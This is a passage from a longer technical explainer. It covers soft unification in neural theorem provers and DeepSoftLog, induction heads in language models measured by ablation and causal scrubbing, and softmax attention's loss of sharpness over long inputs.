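| Second fact alone | `grandpaOf` and `parentOf` | 0.22 |

The query takes the score of its best proof, 0.82. This result is easy to explain because the prover can display the winning proof, whose score comes from a single comparison, between `grandpaOf` and `grandfatherOf`. Ablations are also simpler than in softmax attention, because removing a losing proof doesn't change the score. Removing the second fact lowers the score to 0.41, the score of the best remaining proof.

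### Few ways to fail

A Prolog search stays small mainly because most names differ and so don't match. In the Neural Theorem Prover, a branch fails only if the two expressions have different numbers of arguments, the proof would use the same rule twice, or the proof has reached a fixed depth limit, so nearly every rule takes part in nearly every query.

For example, the reversed query `grandpaOf(bart, abe)` is false, but it also has six proofs, and the best one scores 0.33. The prover has no cutoff score, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to set one.

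The number of proofs grows quickly with the number of facts. Rocktäschel and Riedel consider a knowledge base of 1,000 facts and a rule with two conditions, like the one above. Any of the 1,000 facts can supply a value for `Z`, and for each value the prover has to compare the second condition with all 1,000 facts. A single rule therefore produces 1,000,000 proof scores. To save time, the prover can keep only the highest-scoring partial proofs after the first condition, on the assumption that a low-scoring one rarely leads to the best proof.

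Weir, Clark and Van Durme (2022) had the same problem with *NELLIE*, a system that proves English sentences from about 9,000 science facts. A sentence can match a stored fact if a language model judges that it follows from the fact, and the model's confidence serves as the match score. Weir et al. note that this kind of matching greatly increases search time, because any two symbols might match at any step.

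Soft unification also makes auditing harder. For example, a version of the alarm program could have the rule that `X` calls if there is an alarm and `X` hears it. If the only person known to hear the alarm is John, Prolog can't conclude that Mary calls. The Neural Theorem Prover can, because `hearsAlarm(mary)` matches `hearsAlarm(john)` to the degree that the vectors of `mary` and `john` are similar. An auditor who wants to rule this out has to examine the vectors as well as the rules.

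Such an audit is still possible in a small system. A proof can't score higher than its weakest match, so if no stored fact matches `hearsAlarm(mary)` with a score above 0.2, no proof that uses this rule can score above 0.2. But the auditor has to check many pairs of symbols, and check them again whenever further training changes the vectors.

### Training and the Countries tests

The prover starts with random vectors. During training, it temporarily hides a known fact, tries to prove it from the others, and adjusts the vectors to raise the fact's score. It also randomly replaces constants in known facts to make statements that are probably false, and adjusts the vectors to lower those statements' scores.

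The prover can learn rules in the same way. Rocktäschel and Riedel supplied templates such as `#1(X, Y) if #2(X, Z) and #3(Z, Y)`, in which each numbered placeholder has its own vector. They chose the shape of the rule and the arrangement of its variables, and training found vectors for the predicates.

One of their tests used Countries, a knowledge base of 244 countries, 23 subregions and 5 regions, with facts about where countries are and which ones share a border. The prover had to work out the regions of 20 test countries in three tasks of increasing difficulty:

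- In S1, the knowledge base still contains each test country's subregion, so the prover can reason that a country in Western Europe is in Europe.
- S2 removes the subregions as well, so the prover has to rely on neighboring countries.
- S3 also removes the regions of training countries that border a test country (or one of 20 further countries reserved for development), so the prover may have to use neighbors of neighbors.

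In *Neural Theorem Provers*, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017) report the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations. The area is 100 if every true statement ranks above every false one.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 99.37 ± 0.4 | 87.95 ± 2.8 | 48.44 ± 6.3 |
| Neural Theorem Prover | 90.83 ± 15.4 | 87.40 ± 11.7 | 56.68 ± 17.6 |
| NTPλ | 100.00 ± 0.0 | 93.04 ± 0.4 | 77.26 ± 17.0 |

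NTPλ is the same prover, but its vectors also have to work for ComplEx during training. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the main paper, asked how much the prover contributed. On S3, both the prover and ComplEx seem to matter, since the combination did much better than either method alone.

The plain prover's results varied widely between runs, even on S1, where one simple rule is enough. Rocktäschel and Riedel explain that match scores are very noisy at first and that only the best proof affects the vectors, so the prover can take a long time to learn which symbols are similar. Anyone can calculate a trained prover's answers, but no one could have predicted how well a particular run would turn out from the facts, templates and training method alone.

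### Reading the learned rules

After training, the prover translates each learned rule into readable form by replacing every placeholder with the known predicate whose vector is closest. It also reports a confidence, which is the lowest match score between a placeholder and the name chosen for it. NTPλ learned these three rules on Countries:

```
0.90  locatedIn(X, Y) if locatedIn(X, Z) and locatedIn(Z, Y)
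0.63  locatedIn(X, Y) if neighborOf(X, Z) and locatedIn(Z, Y)
0.32  locatedIn(X, Y) if neighborOf(X, Z) and neighborOf(Z, W) and locatedIn(W, Y)
```

These are the rules needed for S1, S2 and S3, and nobody specified which predicates the prover should use. The rules are easier to read than ComplEx's vectors.

However, the confidence is only an upper bound on the score of a proof that uses the rule. The proof has to match the rule's conclusion to the query and its conditions to stored facts, and no predicate in the query or the facts can be closer to a placeholder than the closest known predicate. The score can be lower than the confidence, for example if the proof also has to match two different countries.

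The third rule's confidence of 0.32 means that at least one of its placeholders is at a distance of about 1.14 from the predicate that replaced it. Countries has only two predicates, `locatedIn` and `neighborOf`, so the translation must use one of them even if neither is close. The printed rule looks as definite as the first one, but in the network no proof that uses it can score above 0.32. The prover can still rank countries correctly with such low scores, as long as false statements score lower. Rudin's objection to simplified explanations applies here, because the printed rule and the network are not the same model.

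The confidence doesn't measure how often a rule is true, either. The second rule has exceptions because neighboring countries can be in different regions, but its 0.63 comes entirely from distances between vectors. On a medical knowledge base, NTPλ learned with a confidence of 0.88 that if A interacts with B and B interacts with C, then A interacts with C. It learned the same pattern for "is a" with a lower confidence, 0.77, even though only the "is a" rule is true by definition.

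Another test used kinship facts with anonymized predicates. NTPλ learned the rule `term15(X, Y) if term5(Y, X)` with a confidence of 0.98. This rule is almost exactly what the network uses, but a reader still can't tell which kinship relations it describes. This is Wentworth's problem of missing labels, and graded matching doesn't cause it here.

### Equivalent programs with different scores

Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, showed that the Neural Theorem Prover can score the same query differently under two programs that imply exactly the same things in ordinary logic. The first program has the rule `eq(X, X) if p(X)` and the facts `p(a)`, `p(b)` and `p(c)`. The second keeps those facts but replaces the rule with the facts `eq(a, a)`, `eq(b, b)` and `eq(c, c)`.

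Suppose the match scores are 0.45 for `a` and `b`, 0.6 for `a` and `c`, and 0.7 for `b` and `c`, and the query is `eq(a, b)`. The conclusion of the rule in the first program repeats the variable `X`, so `a` must match `b`, and the query scores 0.45. In the second program, the query can also match `eq(c, c)`. This requires both `a` and `b` to match `c`, so the query scores 0.6, the lower of those two match scores. With a cut value of 0.5, the query fails in the first program and succeeds in the second.

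The first program never tries `c`, but the second in effect accepts it as a value close to both `a` and `b`, as would one family of algorithms that Kutsia describes.

Rewriting a rule in an equivalent form could also change MYCIN's answers, but only because of its formula for adding up evidence. The Neural Theorem Prover doesn't add up evidence, because it uses only the best proof. If every match score were 0 or 1, `eq(a, b)` would fail in both programs, so their disagreement comes from graded matching. An auditor who first simplifies a program using the ordinary laws of logic may therefore check a program that behaves differently from the original.

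Maene and De Raedt propose four properties that soft unification should have:

- Logically equivalent programs should give a query the same score.
- Replacing a direct match between two symbols with a detour through a third symbol should not raise a proof's score.
- It should be possible for one symbol to lie between two others, as grey lies between white and black.
- Every proof should be able to affect the vectors during training.

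By their analysis, the Neural Theorem Prover has only the third property. They also prove that the second and third properties can't both hold if a proof's score is that of its weakest match. In their example, white matches grey with a score of 0.5, grey matches black with 0.5, and white matches black with only 0.25. The detour from white through grey to black then scores 0.5, twice as much as the direct match. Multiplying the scores instead gives the detour 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as the direct match.

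### DeepSoftLog

Maene and De Raedt built DeepSoftLog on this idea. It treats each match score as the probability that two symbols match. It multiplies the probabilities within a proof, and when a query has several proofs, it computes the probability that at least one of them holds. The match score is still exp(−distance), but the distance is a multiple of the angle between the two symbols' vectors.

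In one of their programs, an earthquake has a probability of 0.2, Mary hears the alarm with a probability of 0.5, and a landslide sets off the alarm. The program has no facts about landslides, but `landslide` matches `earthquake` with a probability of 0.5. The probability that Mary calls is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Scoring by the weakest match, which takes the minimum instead of the product, would give 0.2.

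Maene and De Raedt prove that DeepSoftLog has all four properties, but their proof of the first treats every soft match as an explicit random fact, so it covers only programs that are still equivalent once those facts are written out. The two `eq` programs do not meet this condition. If all three constants can match softly, the first program still gives `eq(a, b)` a score of 0.45. In the second, the detour through `c` has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is less than 0.45 but still raises the score because it is another way for the query to be true. Even if `a` matching `b` and `b` matching `a` count as one event, the total is 1 − 0.55 × 0.58, or about 0.68, so a cut value of 0.5 still separates the two programs. DeepSoftLog's scores have a clearer meaning than the Neural Theorem Prover's, but they still depend on how the programmer states the rules.

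On Countries, DeepSoftLog scored 100.0 on S1, 97.67 on S2 and 97.90 on S3, with a standard deviation of at most 1 point over ten runs. Maene and De Raedt used the same rule templates as the earlier prover. They compared DeepSoftLog with the plain prover, but DeepSoftLog also did better than NTPλ on S2 and S3.

They then removed parts of the design and tested again on S2. Scoring proofs by their weakest match lowered the result from 97.67 to 23.73. Using a Gaussian similarity function lowered it from 97.67 to 28.33. The Gaussian penalizes the square of the distance, so two short steps add a smaller penalty than one long step, which favors detours again. Both changes clearly hurt DeepSoftLog, but they don't show that weakest-match scoring prevents a prover from learning the task, since the original prover used it and scored 87.40 on S2. Maene and De Raedt also describe the Gaussian version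 as slower to converge, so more training might have helped it.

DeepSoftLog can also learn from images. In one experiment, it learned small state machines from sequences of handwritten digits, and Maene and De Raedt point out that a person can inspect the transitions it learned. On the simplest pattern, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged 83.93 for DeepSoftLog and 77.63 for an ordinary recurrent network, but DeepSoftLog's standard deviation was almost 26 points.

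The main disadvantage is that DeepSoftLog can need a lot of computation. Different proofs often share a fact, such as Mary hearing the alarm, so it can't add their probabilities. Computing the exact probability is a kind of counting problem that has no known efficient solution. One shortcut is to keep only the few best proofs, but then the others stop affecting the vectors, and training can get stuck as it did in the original prover.

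### Choosing where symbols may match softly

DeepSoftLog lets the programmer decide which symbols match softly. A constant written `~earthquake` can match `~landslide`, while constants without the tilde match only themselves. If `mary` and `john` have no tilde, Mary can't call because of what John heard. An auditor can confirm this by reading the program, without checking the vectors, which matter only for marked symbols. Maene and De Raedt made soft matching optional partly to keep the search manageable, but this also restores some guarantees of exact rules.

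In Bousi~Prolog, an earlier language that adds similarity-based unification to Prolog, the programmer typically enters the degrees of similarity by hand. An auditor can read these degrees like any other part of the program, but someone has to choose each one. *Higher-Order Pattern Unification Modulo Similarity Relations* (2025) extends this line of research to terms whose variables can stand for functions.

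A threshold can also allow matches to fail again. *Neuro-symbolic Commonsense Social Reasoning* (Chanin and Hunter, 2023) describes a prover that applies social rules of thumb to everyday situations. Two expressions match only if the lowest similarity between their corresponding parts exceeds a threshold. If the similarity function returns 1 for identical names and 0 for all others, and the threshold is 0.5, this is ordinary unification. If each symbol had a fixed vector, an auditor could list every possible match in advance. But the vectors come from a language model that gives the same word different vectors in different sentences, so an auditor can't complete the list without seeing the sentences first.

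Similarity is also limited as a basis for rules because it is symmetric. Every grandfather is a relative, but not every relative is a grandfather. If `grandfatherOf` and `relativeOf` have similar vectors, the Neural Theorem Prover accepts either in place of the other with the same score. *Logic Programming on Knowledge Graph Networks And its Application in Medical Domain* (2026) instead matches differently named predicates according to an order among them, which can distinguish the two directions.

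Some systems make the variables soft as well. *Learning Invariants through Soft Unification* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2019) uses the term for a network that learns which words in an example should act as variables. The network fills each variable with a softmax average of the words in a new example, so a variable may hold a blend of several words. *SoftReason* (2026) handles a rule like the grandfather rule by combining the results for every possible value of `Z`. In the Neural Theorem Prover, each proof gives `Z` one definite value, which is a large part of why people can read the proofs.

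Cui, Chionh and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods*, still describe training soft unification as a significant challenge, partly because so few proofs affect the vectors. They combined neural theorem provers with methods related to ComplEx and cut evaluation time on a large knowledge base by a factor of more than 1,000, with a small loss of accuracy.

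Other researchers keep the logic exact. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that neural theorem provers lack the precision that formal reasoning needs, and pairs a language model with a separate reasoning component whose steps people can inspect. *High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026) uses learned vectors only to decide which rule to try next, while unification still either succeeds or fails. A misleading similarity can slow the search, or make the prover miss a proof if the search has a limit, but it can't make the prover accept an invalid proof.

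## Induction heads: how much of a component an exact rule captures

Rocktäschel and Riedel started with exact rules and made the matching graded. Researchers who study trained language models instead start with a graded component, propose an exact rule that it seems to follow, and measure how well the rule fits. The best-known component of this kind is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", an induction head makes "ley" more likely to come next.

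Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small attention-only models, which have attention layers but no feed-forward networks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then defined them by a test. They give a model the same sequence of random tokens twice. During the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy, and raises that token's score as a prediction. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on common pairs such as "Barack Obama". The rule works for any two tokens, so one could write it with variables, where `before(A, B)` means that `A` came directly before `B`:

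```
predict(B) if current(A) and before(A, B)
```

Prolog would apply this rule only if the current token and the earlier one were identical, whereas an induction head compares them with a dot product.

### How two heads carry out the rule

Suppose a model has read "Mr Dursley met Mrs Durs" as eight tokens:

`Mr` `D` `urs` `ley` `met` `Mrs` `D` `urs`

A single head can't apply the rule, because a match score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and the vector for `ley` at first contains nothing about the token before it. Two heads in different layers can do it together:

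1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token. The vector at position 4 now represents both `ley` and the fact that `urs` came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 8 computes its query from the current token, `urs`. Its key at each position represents the token before that position. The key at position 4 therefore represents `urs` and gets the highest match score.
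3. The induction head copies `ley` from position 4 and raises the score of `ley` as the next token.

At position 5, the current token is `met`, which has not occurred before, so the rule has nothing to copy. In such cases induction heads often use the first token of the text as an attention sink.

The rule alone predicts the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed during training. The model became better at completing later mentions of "Dursley" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". It got worse there because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

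Models can follow the same rule through different mechanisms, though. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second one in OpenAI's GPT-2. In this mechanism, the first head finds previous copies of the current token and copies their positions, and the induction head attends one position later.

### How much of the loss the rule recovers

Olsson and colleagues also include a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood's researchers studied two-layer attention-only models. They replaced a head's attention pattern with one that followed an exact rule, and measured the effect on the model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about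 3.

The researchers compared the damage from using the rule with the damage from removing the head altogether:

loss difference recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the rule) / (loss without the head − original loss)

For example, suppose a model's average loss is 3.00, and it rises to 3.20 without the head. If the loss is 3.07 when the rule sets the head's attention pattern, the rule recovers 0.13 of the 0.20 increase, or 65%.

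For the previous-token head, the rule "attend to the previous token" recovered 99%. For the induction head, Redwood's rule was to attend to the first token and to tokens that followed an exact earlier occurrence of the current one. This recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. Longer matches help when a token has had several successors. If a text contains both "Dursley" and "bursar", `urs` may not determine what comes next unless the `D` before it is also matched.

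The two heads may differ so much because one matches by position and the other by content. Every position after the first has exactly one predecessor, while a token can resemble many others.

The 65% is a share of the average loss, not of the inputs. The rule might work perfectly on some inputs and fail on others, or it might work fairly well on all of them. Improvements on some predictions could also offset losses on others. Redwood replaced only the attention pattern, so the head's own trained matrices still determined what it copied. Scherlis reports that these matrices do some fuzzy matching of tokens with similar meanings, so even recovering 100% in this test would not show that the whole head was exact.

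### What the remainder contains

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a stricter test for explanations of a network. An explanation implies that some activations don't matter for a given output, so researchers replace those activations with ones from another text. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

A follow-up post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies this test to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. The researchers selected tokens after which induction is especially useful. The model's loss on these was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. The standard explanation claims that the query comes only from the current token, the key only from the previous-token head, and the value only from the token to be copied. Tested separately, these three claims recovered 51%, 79% and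 90% of the difference in loss, but together they recovered only 35%.

This result doesn't contradict the earlier 65%. The first test specified where the head attends but not how the model works that out, and the second specified where each query, key and value gets its information. The researchers then improved the explanation in steps:

| Explanation | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 35% |
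| Also includes the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys can depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Three first-layer heads, which mostly attend to copies of the current token, count as attending to the current token itself | 86% |
| The previous-token head behaves differently near certain tokens | 89% |

The last step concerns cases such as "I've", where the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe in two and the previous-token head at `ve` partly skips both pieces and attends to `I`. The head also behaves unusually after "a" and "an" and at periods.

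Another version recovered 91% by letting several first-layer heads run as usual, but the researchers preferred a more specific one. Making an explanation less specific can always raise the percentage it recovers, and an explanation that leaves the whole model unchanged recovers 100%.

Most of these improvements have little to do with similarity. A programmer could write a match on three tokens or an exception for apostrophes as an exact rule. However, causal scrubbing tests only where information comes from, so it can't show whether the head compares that information exactly. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how well an exact rule performs, and the experiment can't show how much of the remaining 11% comes from graded matching.

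### Heads that match by meaning

Olsson and colleagues found clearer signs of graded matching in a model with 13 billion parameters. They describe two heads that copy random tokens, as the definition requires, but also match tokens that are related but not identical.

One of these heads helps with translation. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends from each word to the word in an earlier version that should come next in meaning. Its attention jumps back and forth because the languages order their words differently. The head often attends to the right word without directly raising the score of the right translation. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers have to process its output first.

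The other head matches patterns. The researchers gave the model lines such as "April fish: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. To label a new line that starts with a month and ends with an animal, the head mostly attends to earlier lines of the same type, even if another type of line shares a word with the new one. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on correct positions. (This has no connection with Redwood's 65%.)

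These are a few chosen examples, and Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their larger models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 1,024 attention heads. In one task, the model sees pairs of words labeled "Foo" or "Bar" and has to learn that a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo". The researchers left out any example that shared a word with the question, so exact matching couldn't solve the task.

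They ablated the 3% of heads that scored highest on repeated random tokens. In a separate experiment, they kept these heads but blocked their attention to tokens that followed a token similar to the current one. The table gives the model's accuracy after ten examples, where guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Full model | Induction heads ablated | Only the induction pattern blocked | Random heads ablated |
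|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters (such as X H X H) | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |

The heads that copy random tokens therefore also matter when only the categories match. On word categories, blocking the pattern lowered performance by 17.2 points, while ablating the heads lowered it by 30.0. Either these heads do something besides induction, or the block missed some of the graded matches.

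### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Translation raises another problem for the simple rule, because the rule works on tokens and a word may consist of several. A tokenizer may split "waxwing" into `w`, `ax` and `wing`, and the word's translation may have a different number of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, argue that models have separate heads for copying tokens and for copying whole words or names, which they call concepts.

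To find concept heads, the researchers use a prompt containing random tokens, then a concept, then the same random tokens again. They take one head's output at the last repeated token, just before the concept should start again, and insert it into a run on a prompt whose first half contains unrelated tokens. Then they check whether this raises the probability of the concept's second token, such as `ax`. A head that copied only the next token would raise the probability of the first token, `w`, so a head that raises `ax` a step early probably carries the whole word. To find token heads, they replace the concept with random tokens and measure the effect on the first of them.

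In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested on 1,024 concepts, there was little overlap between the highest-scoring concept heads and token heads. Concept heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, while token heads attend to the next token to be copied. A few heads do both. Single heads also have small effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B has a score of 0.0011, meaning that it raised the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point.

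Ablating many heads at once gave clearer results. The researchers gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a matching list, such as their English translations or antonyms. In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not the copying of nonsense tokens. Ablating token heads did the reverse. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either type of head was enough.

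With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and moved some phrases around. Llama-3-8B, after the same ablation, rewrote a loop in Python code as a more compact expression.

In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. When the Spanish word meant "child", the model produced the Chinese word for "child". These heads appear to carry a meaning that the model can express in several languages.

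The result was less clear for Pythia-6.9B, where ablating token heads also impaired performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest that the two types of head may not have fully separated, since Pythia was trained on far less text than the other models.

### How much induction heads matter

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In-context learning improved suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models never showed this sudden improvement unless the researchers altered them so that each key could include the previous token, which lets a single head do induction. In small attention-only models, ablating induction heads removed almost all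 in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers suggested only that induction heads might account for most in-context learning.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) dispute this for few-shot learning, in which a model sees several examples of a task and then answers a new question of the same kind. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task itself. For instance, adding the average output of function vector heads on antonym examples can make a model produce antonyms in a prompt without useful examples.

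Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters depended mainly on function vector heads. These heads are mostly distinct from induction heads, but they also tend to score high on induction, so ablating induction heads may also remove some function vector heads. When they left the top function vector heads in place, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy little more than ablating random heads did.

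Yin and Steinhardt think this overlap affected Crosbie and Shutova's results. Blocking only the induction pattern doesn't fully answer the objection, because a function vector head that attends to the same positions would also lose its input. The tasks also differ, and letter patterns may depend more on induction than most of Yin and Steinhardt's language tasks do.

The result was the opposite on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same split in three models. It also finds that models rely more on induction heads than an ordinary model does if they gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly.

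Function vector heads may still be connected to induction. Yin and Steinhardt found that many of them start as induction heads early in training. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", whose outputs also act as function vectors.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a related mechanism for sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. After 16 examples, the model gave the answer that was one too high 86% of the time. The heads responsible resemble induction heads, but they carry the operation "add 1" rather than a token, and none of them are function vector heads. The rule "find the earlier case and copy what followed" still roughly describes such a head, but only if "what followed" can be an operation.

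### What an auditor can conclude

An auditor might want to confirm that an induction head copies a token only if the token before it is identical to the current one. Recovering 65% or even 99% of the loss difference isn't enough to confirm this, because rare failures barely affect an average. In the example with losses of 3.00 and 3.20, suppose the rule misses something at one token in a thousand, and the probability of the right token there falls to about a seventh of its value. This raises the loss by 2 at that token and by 0.002 on average, which is 1% of the difference, so the rule would still recover 99%.

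The rule is more useful for prediction and explanation. A researcher can use it to predict that a model will tend to complete a name it has already seen, and can test whether it explains a particular completion by replacing the head with the rule on that input. If the output changes, the explanation is incomplete for that case, even if the rule scores well on average.

An auditor also has to consider other components that could do the same job. After Feucht and colleagues ablated token heads, their models could still give the meaning of a text in other words. Ablating these heads might therefore stop a model from repeating a confidential sentence word for word without stopping it from paraphrasing the sentence.

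To study the remainder, researchers could start with the inputs where substituting the rule changes the loss most, instead of looking at the average. They could then test the effect of similarity by replacing the earlier occurrence of a word with less and less similar words, such as replacing "car" with "automobile", "truck" and "banana". An exact head would stop attending to the token after the earlier occurrence as soon as the word changed. If the head is graded, its attention to that token would decline gradually, and the results would show how different a word has to be before its effect is negligible.

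In a two-layer model, an auditor could also compute the match score for every pair of tokens. The small models of Olsson and colleagues have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which gives about 4.3 billion pairs, which a computer can handle. These scores would cover only the direct comparison between the two tokens, and the scrubbing results show that other first-layer heads also affect the match. In a large model, a table of token pairs would be incomplete because a token's vector depends on the text around it, as it does in Chanin and Hunter's prover.

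## Finding one value among many similar ones

An auditor who had a match score for every pair of tokens still would not know what an attention head retrieves from a particular text, because each token's weight also depends on the scores of all the others. In a database lookup, records that don match the query have no effect on the result. If a hospital stores blood types under patient numbers, a query for patient 5037 returns the same answer whether the table has ten records or ten million. If a clerk enters the same number twice, the database can reject the second record or return both, so the conflict is visible. An attention head retrieving patient 5037's record from a long text also draws on every other record to some degree.

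### How much weight the right item keeps

Suppose the right item has a match score of *s*, and *N* competitors all score lower by a margin *m*. By the softmax formula, the right item's weight is

*a* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + *N*·exp(*s* − *m*)) = 1 / (1 + *N*·exp(−*m*))

The score *s* cancels out, so only the margin and the number of competitors matter.

| Margin | 10 competitors | 100 competitors | 1,000 competitors |
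|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 9.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With a margin of 5, the head puts a weight of about 0.94 on the right item when there are 10 competitors, but only about 0.13 when there are 1,000. The margin needed to keep a weight *a* on the right item among *N* competitors is *m* = ln *N* + ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). A weight of 0.9 among 1,000 competitors therefore requires a margin of 6.9 + 2.2 = 9.1, and every tenfold increase in competitors adds 2.3.

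In real text, competitors have different scores, and each adds its own exp(−*m*) to the denominator. A few close competitors can therefore reduce the right item's weight more than a large amount of unrelated text. A thousand unrelated tokens with a margin of 12 add only about 0.006 in total, while one near copy of the right item, with a margin of 0, adds 1 and halves the right item's weight.

A low weight on the right item doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because the output also depends on the value vectors. If the competing items' value vectors are close to zero, even a small contribution from the right item can determine the result.

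### Proofs that attention loses sharpness

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing a single symbol in an input of *n* symbols changes a transformer's output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*. The proof assumes that no layer can magnify small differences without limit. When the correct answer depends on one symbol, a transformer may still answer correctly, but its confidence approaches 50% as the input grows.

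In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) looked for ways around this limit. They used two tasks on strings of 0s and 1s: deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and deciding whether it begins with a 1. For each task, they set a transformer's weights by hand so that it answers correctly at any length. These transformers made no errors, but they became less confident as the strings got longer, as Hahn's result predicts.

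They then proved that layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can restore the confidence by magnifying arbitrarily small differences. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the calculation to avoid dividing by zero, which makes Hahn's limit apply again.

Trained models did worse than the hand-built ones. Transformers failed to learn the odd-or-even task at all. They did learn to check the first symbol, but models trained on strings of about 10 symbols were hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000. Training is unlikely to find Chiang and Cholak's hand-built solution, which gives every position except the first a value of exactly zero. If the other values are not zero, the margin has to exceed roughly ln *n* to guarantee a correct answer for a string of *n* symbols, so a margin large enough for the short strings used in training can be too small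 for long ones.

Their remedy is to multiply all match scores by ln *n*. With about *n* competitors, *N*·exp(−*m*) then becomes roughly *n* to the power 1 − *m*. For a margin of 1, the right item's weight stays near one half at any length, and for a larger margin it approaches 1 as the length grows. With this change, models learned the first-symbol task perfectly from short strings. The change also raised English-to-Vietnamese translation scores from 11.4 to 12.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, when models were trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths.

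Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved a more general result in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). They assume a finite vocabulary, layers that compute continuous functions, heads that attend to the whole text through softmax, and a temperature above zero. The temperature is a number that divides the scores before softmax, and is 1 in the formula above. Under these assumptions, a head's scores stay within a fixed range however long the text is. If that range has width δ and the temperature is 1, no token among *n* can get a weight above exp(δ)/*n*, so every weight falls toward zero as *n* grows.

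How soon this happens depends on δ, the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a head. The researchers gave two of Google's Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured δ in each head. The average was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. With a δ of 5.69, even a perfect match among 4,000 tokens could get a weight of only about 0.07. But the largest δ in the smaller model was 14.78, which would allow a weight above 0.99. So although the theorem implies that every head eventually loses sharpness as the text gets longer, some heads can stay sharp over texts of ordinary length.

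Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items, and tested it on larger sets. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. To sharpen the weights when they were too spread out, they lowered the temperature, which raised accuracy to 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384. When they built the same adjustment into a Gemma model and fine-tuned the model on 30 algorithmic tasks, the adjustment helped on nearly all of them.

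Lowering the temperature to zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring item, but in larger sets that item is sometimes the wrong one. The theorem doesn't apply to designs that don't force the weights to sum to 1, such as the ReLU head in the attention-sink experiment, but Veličković and colleagues caution that these designs make ranking items harder.

Another approach is to select a few candidates before the softmax step. *MATCH* (Ma, Lo and colleagues, 2026) starts with models that save computation by attending mainly to recent tokens, and adds a separate search that finds relevant earlier passages for them to attend to as well. In the synthetic tests, this search used exact string matching, and it raised the score of one model, Hymba, from 13.8 to 80.3 on the recall task where Hymba had done worst. Much of the gain probably comes from reaching text that the original model couldn't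 attend to, so it doesn't measure the benefit of having fewer competitors. But the design shows that exact matching can choose the candidates for a graded matcher.

### Neutral text and rival statements

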